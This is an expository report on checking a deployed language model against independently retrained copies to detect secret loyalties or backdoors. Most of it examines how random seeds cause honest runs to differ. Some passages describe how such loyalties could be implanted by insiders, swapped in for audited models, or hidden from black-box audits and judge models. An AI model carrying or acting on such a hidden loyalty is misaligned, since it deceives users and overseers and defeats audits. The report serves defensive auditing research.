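# Comparing a Deployed AI Model with a Retrained Copy: How Random Seeds Limit the Detection of Implanted Loyalties

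## What comparing a deployed model with a retrained copy is meant to show

A company that trains an AI language model can document the data, code and settings it used. An independent team can then retrain the model from that documentation and compare the copy with the deployed model. The purpose is to find out whether the original trainers did something they did not document. The main concern here is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of one person or organisation. A copy trained from the documentation alone should lack the loyalty, so the two models should behave differently wherever the loyalty affects the deployed model's behaviour.

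Two training runs that follow the same documentation also produce models that behave differently, even when nobody has implanted a loyalty in either. Anyone designing or judging such a comparison needs to know how large these ordinary differences are and whether a loyalty would stand out from them.

The *deployed model* is the original model in use, whose trainers are under scrutiny. A *reproduction* is a copy that an independent team trains from the documented *recipe*, meaning the data, code and settings of a training run. The recipe does not include the random seed, which is explained below.

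### How developers make a language model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to calculate the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A random number generator sets the starting weights, so the model's first predictions are useless. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model in small batches. After each batch, an algorithm calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to make the tokens that actually came next more probable, then adjusts all the weights slightly. The resulting model, called the base model, can continue almost any text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

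Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually train it on example conversations first, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Post-training also includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Throughout both stages, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from which a run can resume after a failure.

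Computers generate "random" numbers with a fixed calculation that starts from one number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. In a training run, the seed mainly fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Hardware adds some variation too, because many processors add up long lists of numbers in an order that can change from run to run. Computers round at each step, so the order slightly affects the sum. The training recipe doesn't specify any of these details, so it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere, a condition known as underspecification.

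### Secret loyalties and backdoors

The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* counts a model as secretly loyal when its answers or actions serve a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The paper calls this actor the *principal* and gives as examples a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. If a developer states in its published rules that the model will favour somebody, the loyalty is overt, and the paper allows that markets, governance and public scrutiny may be able to deal with it.

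A loyalty also has an *activation condition*, the circumstances in which it affects the model's behaviour. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research agenda from an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes two forms. In one, the model pursues its hidden goal all the time and decides for itself when to act. In the other, it pursues the goal only after a password appears in its input.

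The password form resembles a backdoor, an older and much better studied threat. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes loyalties from backdoors by what the attacker specifies. Someone who builds a backdoor chooses both a trigger and a response in advance, such as writing insecure code whenever the prompt mentions the year 2026. Someone who builds a loyalty specifies only a goal, such as advancing a certain person's interests. The model then has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of detection and pick an action. A password can start this reasoning, but it does not determine which action the model picks.

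Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting models from covert modification, instead distinguish crude biases from scheming loyalties by the model's capability. The attacker's technique may be identical in both cases, and the same poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias could give a more capable one a scheming loyalty. They judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and agency for the sophisticated form but might soon acquire them. The two accounts are compatible, and both imply that a tester comparing models cannot expect one fixed input that always produces one fixed output. Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector, looks for such a shortcut by computing the smallest change to an input that pushes a classifier towards each possible label. A loyalty that depends on the model's judgement may leave no such shortcut.

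Comparing the deployed model with a retrained copy avoids this problem because it requires no theory of what a loyalty looks like inside the network. But the prompts must meet the activation condition, and if that condition is a password the testers don't know, their prompts are very unlikely to contain it by chance. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built test models of three sizes with narrow loyalties. Auditors who could only question the models mostly failed to detect the loyalties, even when they knew the principal.

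### Why the trainers themselves need checking

Most security measures protect a model from outsiders, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that the most likely source of a secret loyalty is an executive at a leading AI company. Executives have great power over their companies, and fewer people will be able to notice irregularities as AI systems take over AI development. An executive could instruct an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors until a later model is deployed in a government or an army. According to the report, doing this to a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult in April 2025 because it took so much technical work, but automation could remove that obstacle.

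Banerjee and Aarne, by contrast, consider nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, though they add that the two categories overlap because intelligence services recruit employees. They single out executives because senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly on the data and the weights and attract less attention.

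For a retraining check, the ranking matters less than who has access to the data. Anyone can put poisoned text on public websites in the hope that it ends up in pretraining data. Post-training data mostly come from private sources, so tampering with them usually requires an insider. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An insider could easily leave that many documents out of the records. A loyalty that generalises to new situations probably needs more data than a simple backdoor, according to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, but nobody has established how much more.

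To guard against insiders, Forethought's 2025 report recommends that different teams control different stages of development, that several people review all the code, and that auditors have access to the model's internals and training data. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights, immediately after training. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so it is a good way to detect later tampering, but it can't reveal a loyalty implanted during training because the weights were already compromised when the fingerprint was taken.

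According to Forethought's 2026 agenda, better-protected companies would prevent anyone from swapping the deployed model for another, audit the trained model, and keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. Its author suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies did only the auditing. The easiest attack is then to fine-tune a separate disloyal model and secretly deploy it in place of the audited one. Comparing the deployed model with reproductions could in principle expose both a swap and undocumented training data, because in either case the recipe would not have produced the deployed model. But the independent team needs a recipe it can trust to be complete, and a company that keeps no reliable record of its data cannot supply one.

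### The precedent in software

Software engineers have faced a similar problem with compilers, the programs that translate source code into files a computer can run. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly inserts malicious code into the programs it translates, including new versions of itself. The attacker can then delete every trace of the attack from the source code, so reading the source doesn't reveal it. Recompiling the clean source doesn't remove the malicious code, because the corrupted compiler inserts it again.

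The answer that David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out is to rebuild the suspect program by an independent route. It takes two steps and a comparison:

1. Take the source code of the suspect compiler's parent, the compiler that supposedly built it. Compile this source with a different, trusted compiler. The resulting file differs from the original parent, because different compilers generate different code, but as a program it does the same job.
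2. Use this rebuilt parent to compile the source code of the suspect compiler.
3. Compare the outcome with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If nobody has tampered with anything, the two files are identical because two programs with the same logic have processed the same input. An attacker who corrupted one compiler would also have to corrupt the trusted compiler to pass the comparison, and the defender chooses the trusted compiler, possibly long after the attack. Wheeler formally proved that the method works and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the industrial compiler GCC and a small one with deliberately malicious code. The method is strong because the files should match exactly, so even one unexplained bit of difference is evidence that something is wrong.

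According to Wheeler, a pass shows that the executable corresponds to its source code, so a reviewer can rely on the source to learn what the program does. The program could still be harmful. In 2016, for instance, users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding calls to the company's data-collection functions to the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that his method would not typically catch this.

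For a language model, the recipe takes the place of the source code, and the same limit applies. If the poison is in the documented data, an honest reproduction is likely to absorb it too, and the two models will then behave alike. Someone still has to examine the recipe, which is far harder than reviewing a compiler's source. Banerjee and Aarne describe one attack, Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned samples went undetected by a judge model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it would produce.

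### From identical files to similar behaviour

Wheeler's method fails for neural networks at the third step. The method requires the parent compiler to be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. A compiler may use random numbers as long as the user can set the seed. Large training runs generally do not meet this condition, so two honest runs of the same recipe end with different weights. Banerjee and Aarne consider this a serious gap because auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. They call for research on deterministic runs that outsiders could repeat exactly, and on records of every training step, including seeds and data batches, though they expect such records to create major storage problems.

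Repeating the original training run exactly could also miss a backdoor. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that an attacker can, in the extreme case, implant a backdoor merely by reordering the training data. If a team retrained the model using the trainers' own ordering, it would reproduce the backdoor and find a perfect match. The team can avoid this by drawing its own seed, but then it can't expect the files to be identical.

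The team therefore has to compare the models' behaviour instead of their weights. It gives the deployed model and the reproductions the same prompts and measures how their answers differ, or how far apart their probabilities for the next token are. A useful measure has to show clean models as similar to one another. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) rejects an existing technique, IPGuard, because it fails to do this. IPGuard compares image classifiers on inputs close to the border between two labels, and changing only the starting weights moves those borders so much that two clean models look unrelated.

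Because honestly trained models can differ from one another, the team has to ask whether the deployed model differs from the retrained copies in an unusual way. Suppose honest trainers ran the recipe many times, with a new seed each time. The result would be a large collection of models, all legitimate products of the recipe. Each reproduction is one draw from that collection. The null hypothesis, the assumption the test challenges, is that the deployed model is one more draw from it. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking post-training that a customer has bought from an outside provider, builds on a related idea. The customer publishes the training procedure, which defines a set of honest training trajectories, and auditors check whether the provider's run belongs to that set.

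If the deployed model differs from the reproductions much more than they differ from one another, the null hypothesis becomes hard to maintain. Its training probably departed from the recipe, although an innocent change that someone forgot to record would have the same effect as a loyalty. The central question for anyone who wants to use the method is whether a real loyalty would produce such a gap. That depends on the loyalty's size relative to the run-to-run spread, which is the amount by which a measured behaviour varies among honest runs of one recipe.

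### What researchers have tried so far

Nobody appears to have published, or even proposed in detail, a comparison of a whole deployed model with independently retrained copies to look for a secret loyalty. *OVIG* replays only the intervals between checkpoints. *SciCheck* (2026) spot-checks a training run by replaying ten segments of 50 steps each, and its experiments use small networks, including one that reconstructs images of handwritten digits. The Mystery Shopping paper compares whole models, but it looks for backdoors. Forethought's 2026 agenda suggests training a smaller model to imitate the suspect one on data without the password, then checking whether the two diverge more when the password is present. It proposes measuring this with KL divergence, which is zero when two models' predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. But the smaller model would learn from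 the suspect one, so it would not be an independent reproduction.

Jia and colleagues come closest to a working version of this comparison. A customer rents computing power from several cloud providers and fears that one of them will insert a backdoor. The customer divides the training run into short stretches and, for a random selection of these, sends the same checkpoint and task to several providers, then measures the distance between every pair of updated models they return. Honest providers' models differ slightly because of data order and hardware noise, but they form a cluster. If a provider has also trained a backdoor into its model, that model falls outside the cluster. In a trial where half of the providers each inserted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them.

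The result is encouraging for the general approach and required no guess about what the backdoors looked like, but the conditions were favourable. All the models started from the same weights and trained only briefly before the comparison, to keep honest runs from drifting apart. Jia and colleagues also assume that any backdoor alters the model's overall behaviour. Reproductions that start from scratch have an entire training run to diverge, and a loyalty that activates only under narrow conditions may change very little outside the few conversations that concern its principal.

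## Why the same training recipe produces different models

Even without tampering, runs of the same recipe produce models that behave differently, partly because the training data do not determine everything a model does and partly because training magnifies very small differences between runs.

### What underspecification means

Developers usually judge a model on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if, with the data and model design fixed, it could return many different functions whose average error on data like the training data is close to the lowest possible. Held-out data cannot distinguish these functions, so arbitrary choices such as the seed decide which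 one the developer gets.

D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic forecasting model with two unknowns, the transmission rate and the number of days people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the infectious period. A transmission rate of 0.5 a day with five infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3, and so does a rate of 0.4 with ten days. They found pairs of values that fitted the early cases identically but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The starting guess determined which pair the fitting procedure returned.

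A model can also behave badly because its training data are misleading. Some classifiers of skin lesions rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks predict cancer in the training photographs, so every honest run would tend to learn to rely on them. In a retraining check, a flaw of this kind largely cancels out because the deployed model and the reproductions share it. Underspecification, by contrast, makes honest models differ from one another, which creates the run-to-run spread.

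### A worked example with two weights

Suppose a model has two input features, x1 and x2, and outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2. In each training example, the two features and the correct answer all have the same value, x. The model then outputs (w1 + w2)·x, which is correct whenever w1 + w2 = 1.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. For squared error, that effect is 2(w1 + w2 − 1)x² for both w1 and w2, so the two weights always move by the same amount. Their sum approaches 1, and the difference between them never changes.

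| Starting weights | Change to each weight | Final weights | Answer to (1, 1) | Answer to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −0.2) | +0.4 | (0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 0.8 |
| (−0.1, 0.3) | +0.4 | (0.3, 0.7) | 1 | 0.3 |

Both models fit the training data perfectly and would pass any held-out test, but they disagree on the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) proves a general version of this result for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. If the training inputs vary only in some directions, the final weights are the sum of a part determined by the data alone and the part of the starting weights at right angles to all the training inputs. In the example above, the data contribute (0.5, 0.5) to both models, while the starting weights contribute (0.3, −0.3)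 to one and (−0.2, 0.2) to the other. Large networks do not preserve their starting weights this neatly, although *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites research in which language models kept identifiable traces of their training seed.

The example also shows why tampering can be hard to recognise. Suppose the trainers secretly add one training example with the input (1, 0) and the answer 0.9. The weights will end at (0.9, 0.1) whatever the seed, and the model will still fit all the documented data. But an honest run that started at (0.5, −0.3) would reach the same weights. An answer of 0.9 to that input is suspicious only if honest runs rarely give an answer that high, and the independent team has to run the recipe several times to find out.

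### When the seed decides which rule a model learns

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models on a similarly ambiguous task. The models had to turn a statement into a question by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. The correct rule moves the main clause's verb, while a simpler rule moves the first such verb in the sentence. Both rules give the right question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but the simpler rule gives an ungrammatical question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". All the training questions were consistent with both rules.

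The researchers trained models from 50 seeds on each of several datasets, and every model answered the ambiguous held-out questions perfectly. They then tested the models on unambiguous sentences, where a model that follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that follows the simpler rule scores 0%. The scores depended on the training statements that the model only had to copy. All 50 models failed to learn the correct rule when none of these statements had a clause nested in the middle, and the models strongly favoured it when all of them did. With certain mixtures, the result varied by seed, and some runs settled at 100%, some at 0%, and others kept switching between the rules during training.

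These models had a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to larger models. But others have found similar clusters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models differing only in their seed tended either to learn to add numbers longer than those in training or to fail at it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sudden, seed-dependent gains in larger language models.

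Clusters complicate a retraining check. If untampered runs fall into two groups, their average describes neither group, and a few retrained copies could all land in the same one. An untampered deployed model from the other group would then look like an outlier.

### Stress tests on practical models

To find out whether models built for practical use are underspecified, D'Amour and colleagues used stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to show how a model behaves where the ordinary test gives no information. A stress test might use blurred photographs, examine one group of patients separately, or compare two sentences that differ in a single word. Their procedure was as follows:

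1. Train the same model several times, changing only the seed or a similarly arbitrary detail.
2. Confirm that the resulting models score almost equally on held-out data.
3. Give all of them the same stress tests and measure how much the results vary.

They also checked whether the held-out score predicted the stress-test result, and whether the variation was larger than chance would produce with a limited number of examples. They regard the method as conservative, because changing the seed yields only some of the models the recipe could produce.

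In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Some other changes, such as brightness, increased the standard deviation much less. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings, the copies had similar accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but two copies gave different labels to 51% of the images on average, compared with 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

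The medical results were more mixed. Ten models for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the seed of their final training stage, varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Two of them estimated risk about equally well for each of the four familiar cameras but differed clearly on the new one. The evidence from ten models for diagnosing skin conditions was weaker. Only one of the four skin types tested separately showed more variation than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), which is not very surprising with four tests.

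In the case most relevant to secret loyalties, the researchers pretrained a 340-million-parameter version of BERT, a language model from 2018, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They checked whether each of the 100 resulting models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for many other professions. They then measured how strongly these preferences correlated with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although all of them did the rating task about equally well. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among models of different types, so changing the seed changed the correlation about as much as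 changing the type of model. Models from the same pretraining run also tended to resemble one another, which suggests that some of the differences arose in pretraining and persisted through fine-tuning.

Nobody implanted these gender associations, but their strength varied more than twofold between training runs. A tester who measures how favourably a model treats a politician or company should expect some similar variation. BERT is much smaller than current models, so its results show that the problem exists but not how large it would be today.

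### How training magnifies tiny differences

Reusing the original seed risks reproducing a backdoor that depends on the order of the data, and it does not guarantee an identical model. The seed does not control the rounding errors that depend on the order in which processors add numbers. In the 32-bit number format common in machine learning, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The errors in a real training run are usually far smaller.

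Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much each source of randomness matters. For each source, they trained an image classifier 100 times, varying that source and holding the others fixed. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and their baseline model reached 90% accuracy.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two models disagreed |
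|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Processor arithmetic only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent had almost the same effect as replacing all the starting weights. In one pair of runs that differed only in this way, the accuracy gap was 0.18 points after the first pass through the data, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. The runs produced different models, both with about 90% accuracy. A small language model behaved similarly. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) replicated the finding for long training runs by multiplying a single weight by 1.001.

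The differences grow because each step of training depends on the last. A changed weight slightly alters the model's predictions, which alters the next adjustment to many other weights. But in a linear model like the two-weight example, a tiny initial difference stays tiny. Summers and Dinneen found that linear models that started one bit apart made identical predictions on the whole test set. Adding a single hidden layer, a set of intermediate calculations between input and output, made training unstable.

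Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when during training this instability occurs. They trained a network up to a certain point, made two copies, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both with identical data and random choices. At the start of training, changing a single weight reliably made the copies diverge. After 0.5% of training, the same small changes had much less effect. Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, still found nearly the full variation in accuracy when they introduced randomness a tenth of the way through. This is probably partly because they let the randomness continue until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else identical. The two studies also measured divergence differently. Ordinary training runs have continuing randomness, so Summers and Dinneen's result may be the better guide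 to them.

Most of these experiments used small image classifiers, but *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) lists several studies in which small or fine-tuned language models diverged even when every seed was fixed.

### Why the weights themselves are a poor basis for comparison

Two networks can have very different weights and compute the same function. Each hidden layer consists of units, each of which computes one number from the previous layer and passes it to the next. If two units in a layer swap places and keep all their connections, the network's outputs stay the same, but the weights appear in a different order in the file. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, calculate that ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 such rearrangements, compared with roughly 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Only the randomness of the run determines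 which of these equivalent versions training produces. A large distance between two models' weights is therefore no evidence that they behave differently.

One could try to undo the rearrangement first. Ainsworth and colleagues developed methods that reorder the units of one network to match the most similar units of another. To test the match, they blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions. For two independently trained image classifiers, the blended networks performed about as well as the originals, which rarely happens without reordering. This result doesn't show that the two classifiers gave the same answers.

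When Kwok and colleagues tried this kind of reordering on their diverged copies, it did not improve the blends. They concluded that the copies had probably learned different functions, though they could not rule out that a better matching method would succeed. They also noted that networks that blend perfectly can still differ on individual examples. A retraining check would therefore still need to compare the models' behaviour, even if their weights aligned well.

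### How much of the variation is only noise

Jordan argues that much of the variation between runs matters less than it appears to. He trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, and the best runs exceeded 95%. He then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, so the successful seeds had been lucky with particular images and had not produced better models.

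Errors on different images were almost independent of each other. For example, 36.2% of the models classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the models should have got both right, and 21.83% did. Jordan used this near-independence to separate luck from real differences in quality. If a fraction *p* of the runs gets an image wrong, independent luck on that image contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number of errors. Summing these contributions over all *n* images and dividing by *n*² gives the variance in the overall error rate that luck alone would produce. Subtracting this from the observed variance, with a small correction for the size of the test set, gives an estimate of the real variation in quality. Its standard deviation was 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the observed standard deviation.

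The ImageNet results of D'Amour and colleagues agree with this. The small differences in accuracy among their 50 classifiers on ordinary photographs were consistent with randomly distributed errors, but the differences on ObjectNet were not. Jordan's argument is therefore convincing for average performance on familiar inputs. An honest deployed model should score almost the same as its reproductions on those inputs, so any real gap would be informative.

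But models with equal averages can still give different answers. In Jordan's longest runs, two models with different seeds still disagreed on about 5% of the test images. A tester who compares answers to a single prompt will therefore often find a difference that is not evidence of a loyalty. Combining many prompts reduces this noise because independent errors tend to cancel out. It does not remove a tendency that affects all the prompts together, such as BERT's gender associations, which is harder to distinguish from a loyalty.

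Jordan points out that his conclusion also fails for unusual inputs. He trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on several test sets. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on the ordinary test set and 0.071 on a newer one built to resemble it. On sketches of the same kinds of object it was 0.257, so a group of 50 models would typically include two whose true accuracy differed by more than a point. This fits the theory of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in which the starting weights matter most for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Jordan also found that fine-tuning the larger version of BERT was an exception, with unstable results even on ordinary test data.

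A secret loyalty is likely to appear on rare or unusual prompts, where honest models also differ most. A tester can't measure the spread on one kind of unusual prompt and assume it applies to another. A classifier's accuracy on sketches barely correlated with its accuracy on ObjectNet, and D'Amour and colleagues found similarly weak correlations among most of their language stress tests. The independent team therefore has to measure the run-to-run spread on the same kinds of prompts it uses to look for the loyalty.

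## How far separate pretraining runs differ

The most direct way to measure the run-to-run spread is to pretrain a language model several times, changing only the seed, and compare the results. Few groups have done this because each repetition costs as much as the original run. The main studies include 8 to 25 models of a given size, all small by current standards.

### Twenty-five copies of BERT

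Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained 25 copies of BERT-Base, the smaller of Google's two original BERT models, each with different starting weights and data order. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised processors. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, so it needs fine-tuning on examples before it can perform most tasks. The researchers fine-tuned every copy five times on each of eight language tasks from the GLUE collection, then calculated how often two models gave the same answer to the same question.

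| Task | Same pretraining run, separate fine-tuning | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a film review is positive (SST-2) | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| Spot duplicate questions (QQP) | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| Decide whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| The same kind of decision, with little training data (RTE) | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| The MNLI models on misleading sentence pairs (HANS) | 88.3% | 81.9% |

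On the ordinary tasks, fine-tuning alone accounts for most of the disagreement, and a different pretraining run typically adds only one or two percentage points. It adds more than six points on the misleading pairs, which test whether a model wrongly assumes that a sentence implies anything made of its own words. For example, "The lawyer near the judge slept" contains the words "the judge slept" but does not imply that the judge slept. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

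Sellam and colleagues also measured gender bias, using a method similar to that of D'Amour and colleagues. They trained five small classifiers on top of each copy for a pronoun task, then correlated the models' choices with the share of women in 60 occupations. Accuracy was similar across copies, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

Some of that range comes from the classifiers. The copies' five-result averages have a standard deviation of 0.11. If pretraining made no difference, it would be 0.05, the same as for averages of five results grouped at random. The ratio of the squares suggests that the classifiers explain only about a fifth of the variance between the copies' averages. As a check, the researchers trained 25 more classifiers on each of five copies. One copy averaged 0.37 and another 0.57, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.009).

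The researchers also deliberately changed the training by continuing to pretrain each copy on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, a clear effect across 25 pairs of models. But individual models' correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4 after the change, overlapping with those from before it. Nobody could tell from a correlation of 0.3 alone whether a model's training had included the swapped text. A retraining check has the same problem because there is only one deployed model.

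### The original BERT beside its copies

Sellam and colleagues then compared their copies with the BERT that Google had released. This was in effect a retraining check on a model that nobody suspects was tampered with, and the released model did not fully match the copies.

On most tasks, the original scored between the best and worst copies. It beat all 25 at identifying duplicate questions but scored below all 25 on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. On the newer version of SQuAD, the researchers estimated that the original scored 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points below the copies' average. They used their Multi-Bootstrap method, which accounts for the limited number of both seeds and test questions.

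That interval is for the average of the copies, so it shows only that the original scored below average, as half of all honest runs might. A score outside the copies' whole range is stronger evidence, although even an honest 26th run would have a 2-in-26 chance of scoring above or below all the other 25 on any given test. Across ten tests, one such result would not be surprising. The duplicate-question score could be due to chance, but the SQuAD gap looks like a real difference in training.

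Google's exact training text was not available, so the researchers used a newer collection that others gathered by the same method. They trained on 512-token passages throughout, whereas Google had used 128-token passages for 90% of the run. They also trained for two million steps instead of the documented one million. Copies trained for one million steps matched the original on SQuAD but scored lower on GLUE, while copies trained for two million matched it on GLUE but scored higher on SQuAD. Even with the original code and a detailed paper, the team struggled to find a single group of settings that matched the original on everything.

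Small gaps in the recipe can therefore push an untampered original outside the range of its reproductions.

### Agreement and outliers in the PolyPythias

Today's assistants are built on models that, unlike BERT, are trained to predict the next token, so the BERT results might not apply to them. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues repeated the pretraining of Pythia, a family of next-token models with public data and code. They did nine new runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, 45 in all, which gave ten models of each size including the originals. Every run used the same settings and the same 300 billion tokens of English text, but different starting weights and a different data order.

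Within each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent. Individual answers were not. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. At the end of training, the Pythia models had a kappa of about 0.5 on two science tests. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, as they would with four answer options used equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of them. The BERT copies agreed far more often, probably in part because they had been fine-tuned on thousands of examples of each task, while the small Pythia models had not been and got many questions wrong.

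Longer training did not make the seeds agree more. Agreement between them peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models had barely begun to give non-random answers. It fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. Over the same period, each run increasingly settled on its own final answers. The researchers suspect the early peak arose because all the models chose the same wrong answers at first.

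Two of the 50 runs went wrong, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. To find outliers, the team used four tests on which every model beat chance, calculated the average and standard deviation for each model size, and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average. Both flagged runs had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error during training. Simple statistics of their weights, such as overall size and variance, began to differ from those of the other eight runs of that size long before the test scores dropped.

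Two failures in ten runs matter a great deal to a team that can run only a few reproductions, because one failed run would greatly widen the apparent spread and could hide a real anomaly in the deployed model. The team can detect this kind of failure from the training loss, without looking at the behaviour under test. It would also need the original run's loss record, in case the deployed model is the outlier.

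The Pythia models also varied widely on measures of gender bias, but the researchers attribute this to unreliable tests with few or badly written questions. The BERT evidence suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because the difference between the two BERT copies remained after repeating the classifier 25 times and accounting for the small number of occupations. Unreliable tests and real differences between copies can both contribute to the variation, and a tester has to separate them.

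### Models with one to seven billion parameters

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained the largest models in these studies. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each, following the design of Meta's Llama 2. Each was trained on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. The table gives the results for six of the benchmarks (standard tests).

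| Benchmark | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard deviation from the choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the likely continuation) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Big-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
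| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |

The last column estimates how much one model's score would change on a new set of similar questions. It is the published 95% confidence interval divided by 1.96, which puts it on the same scale as the seed column. In a retraining check, all the models answer the same questions, so the seed column gives the relevant spread. That spread is about one percentage point or less on every test with more than 200 questions.

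On a common scale, scores vary more between seeds than the choice of questions would explain on five benchmarks, including Big-Bench Hard. Madaan and colleagues describe the variation between seeds as generally well below the confidence interval, but they compare one standard deviation with an interval that extends almost two in each direction. Jordan argues that much of the variation between runs is luck on individual questions, but independent luck cannot produce a spread larger than the figure in the last column, and it reaches that limit only if all the questions are equally hard. The ten models therefore probably differ in something that affects many Big-Bench Hard questions together. For TriviaQA, the excess is too small to mean much with ten models.

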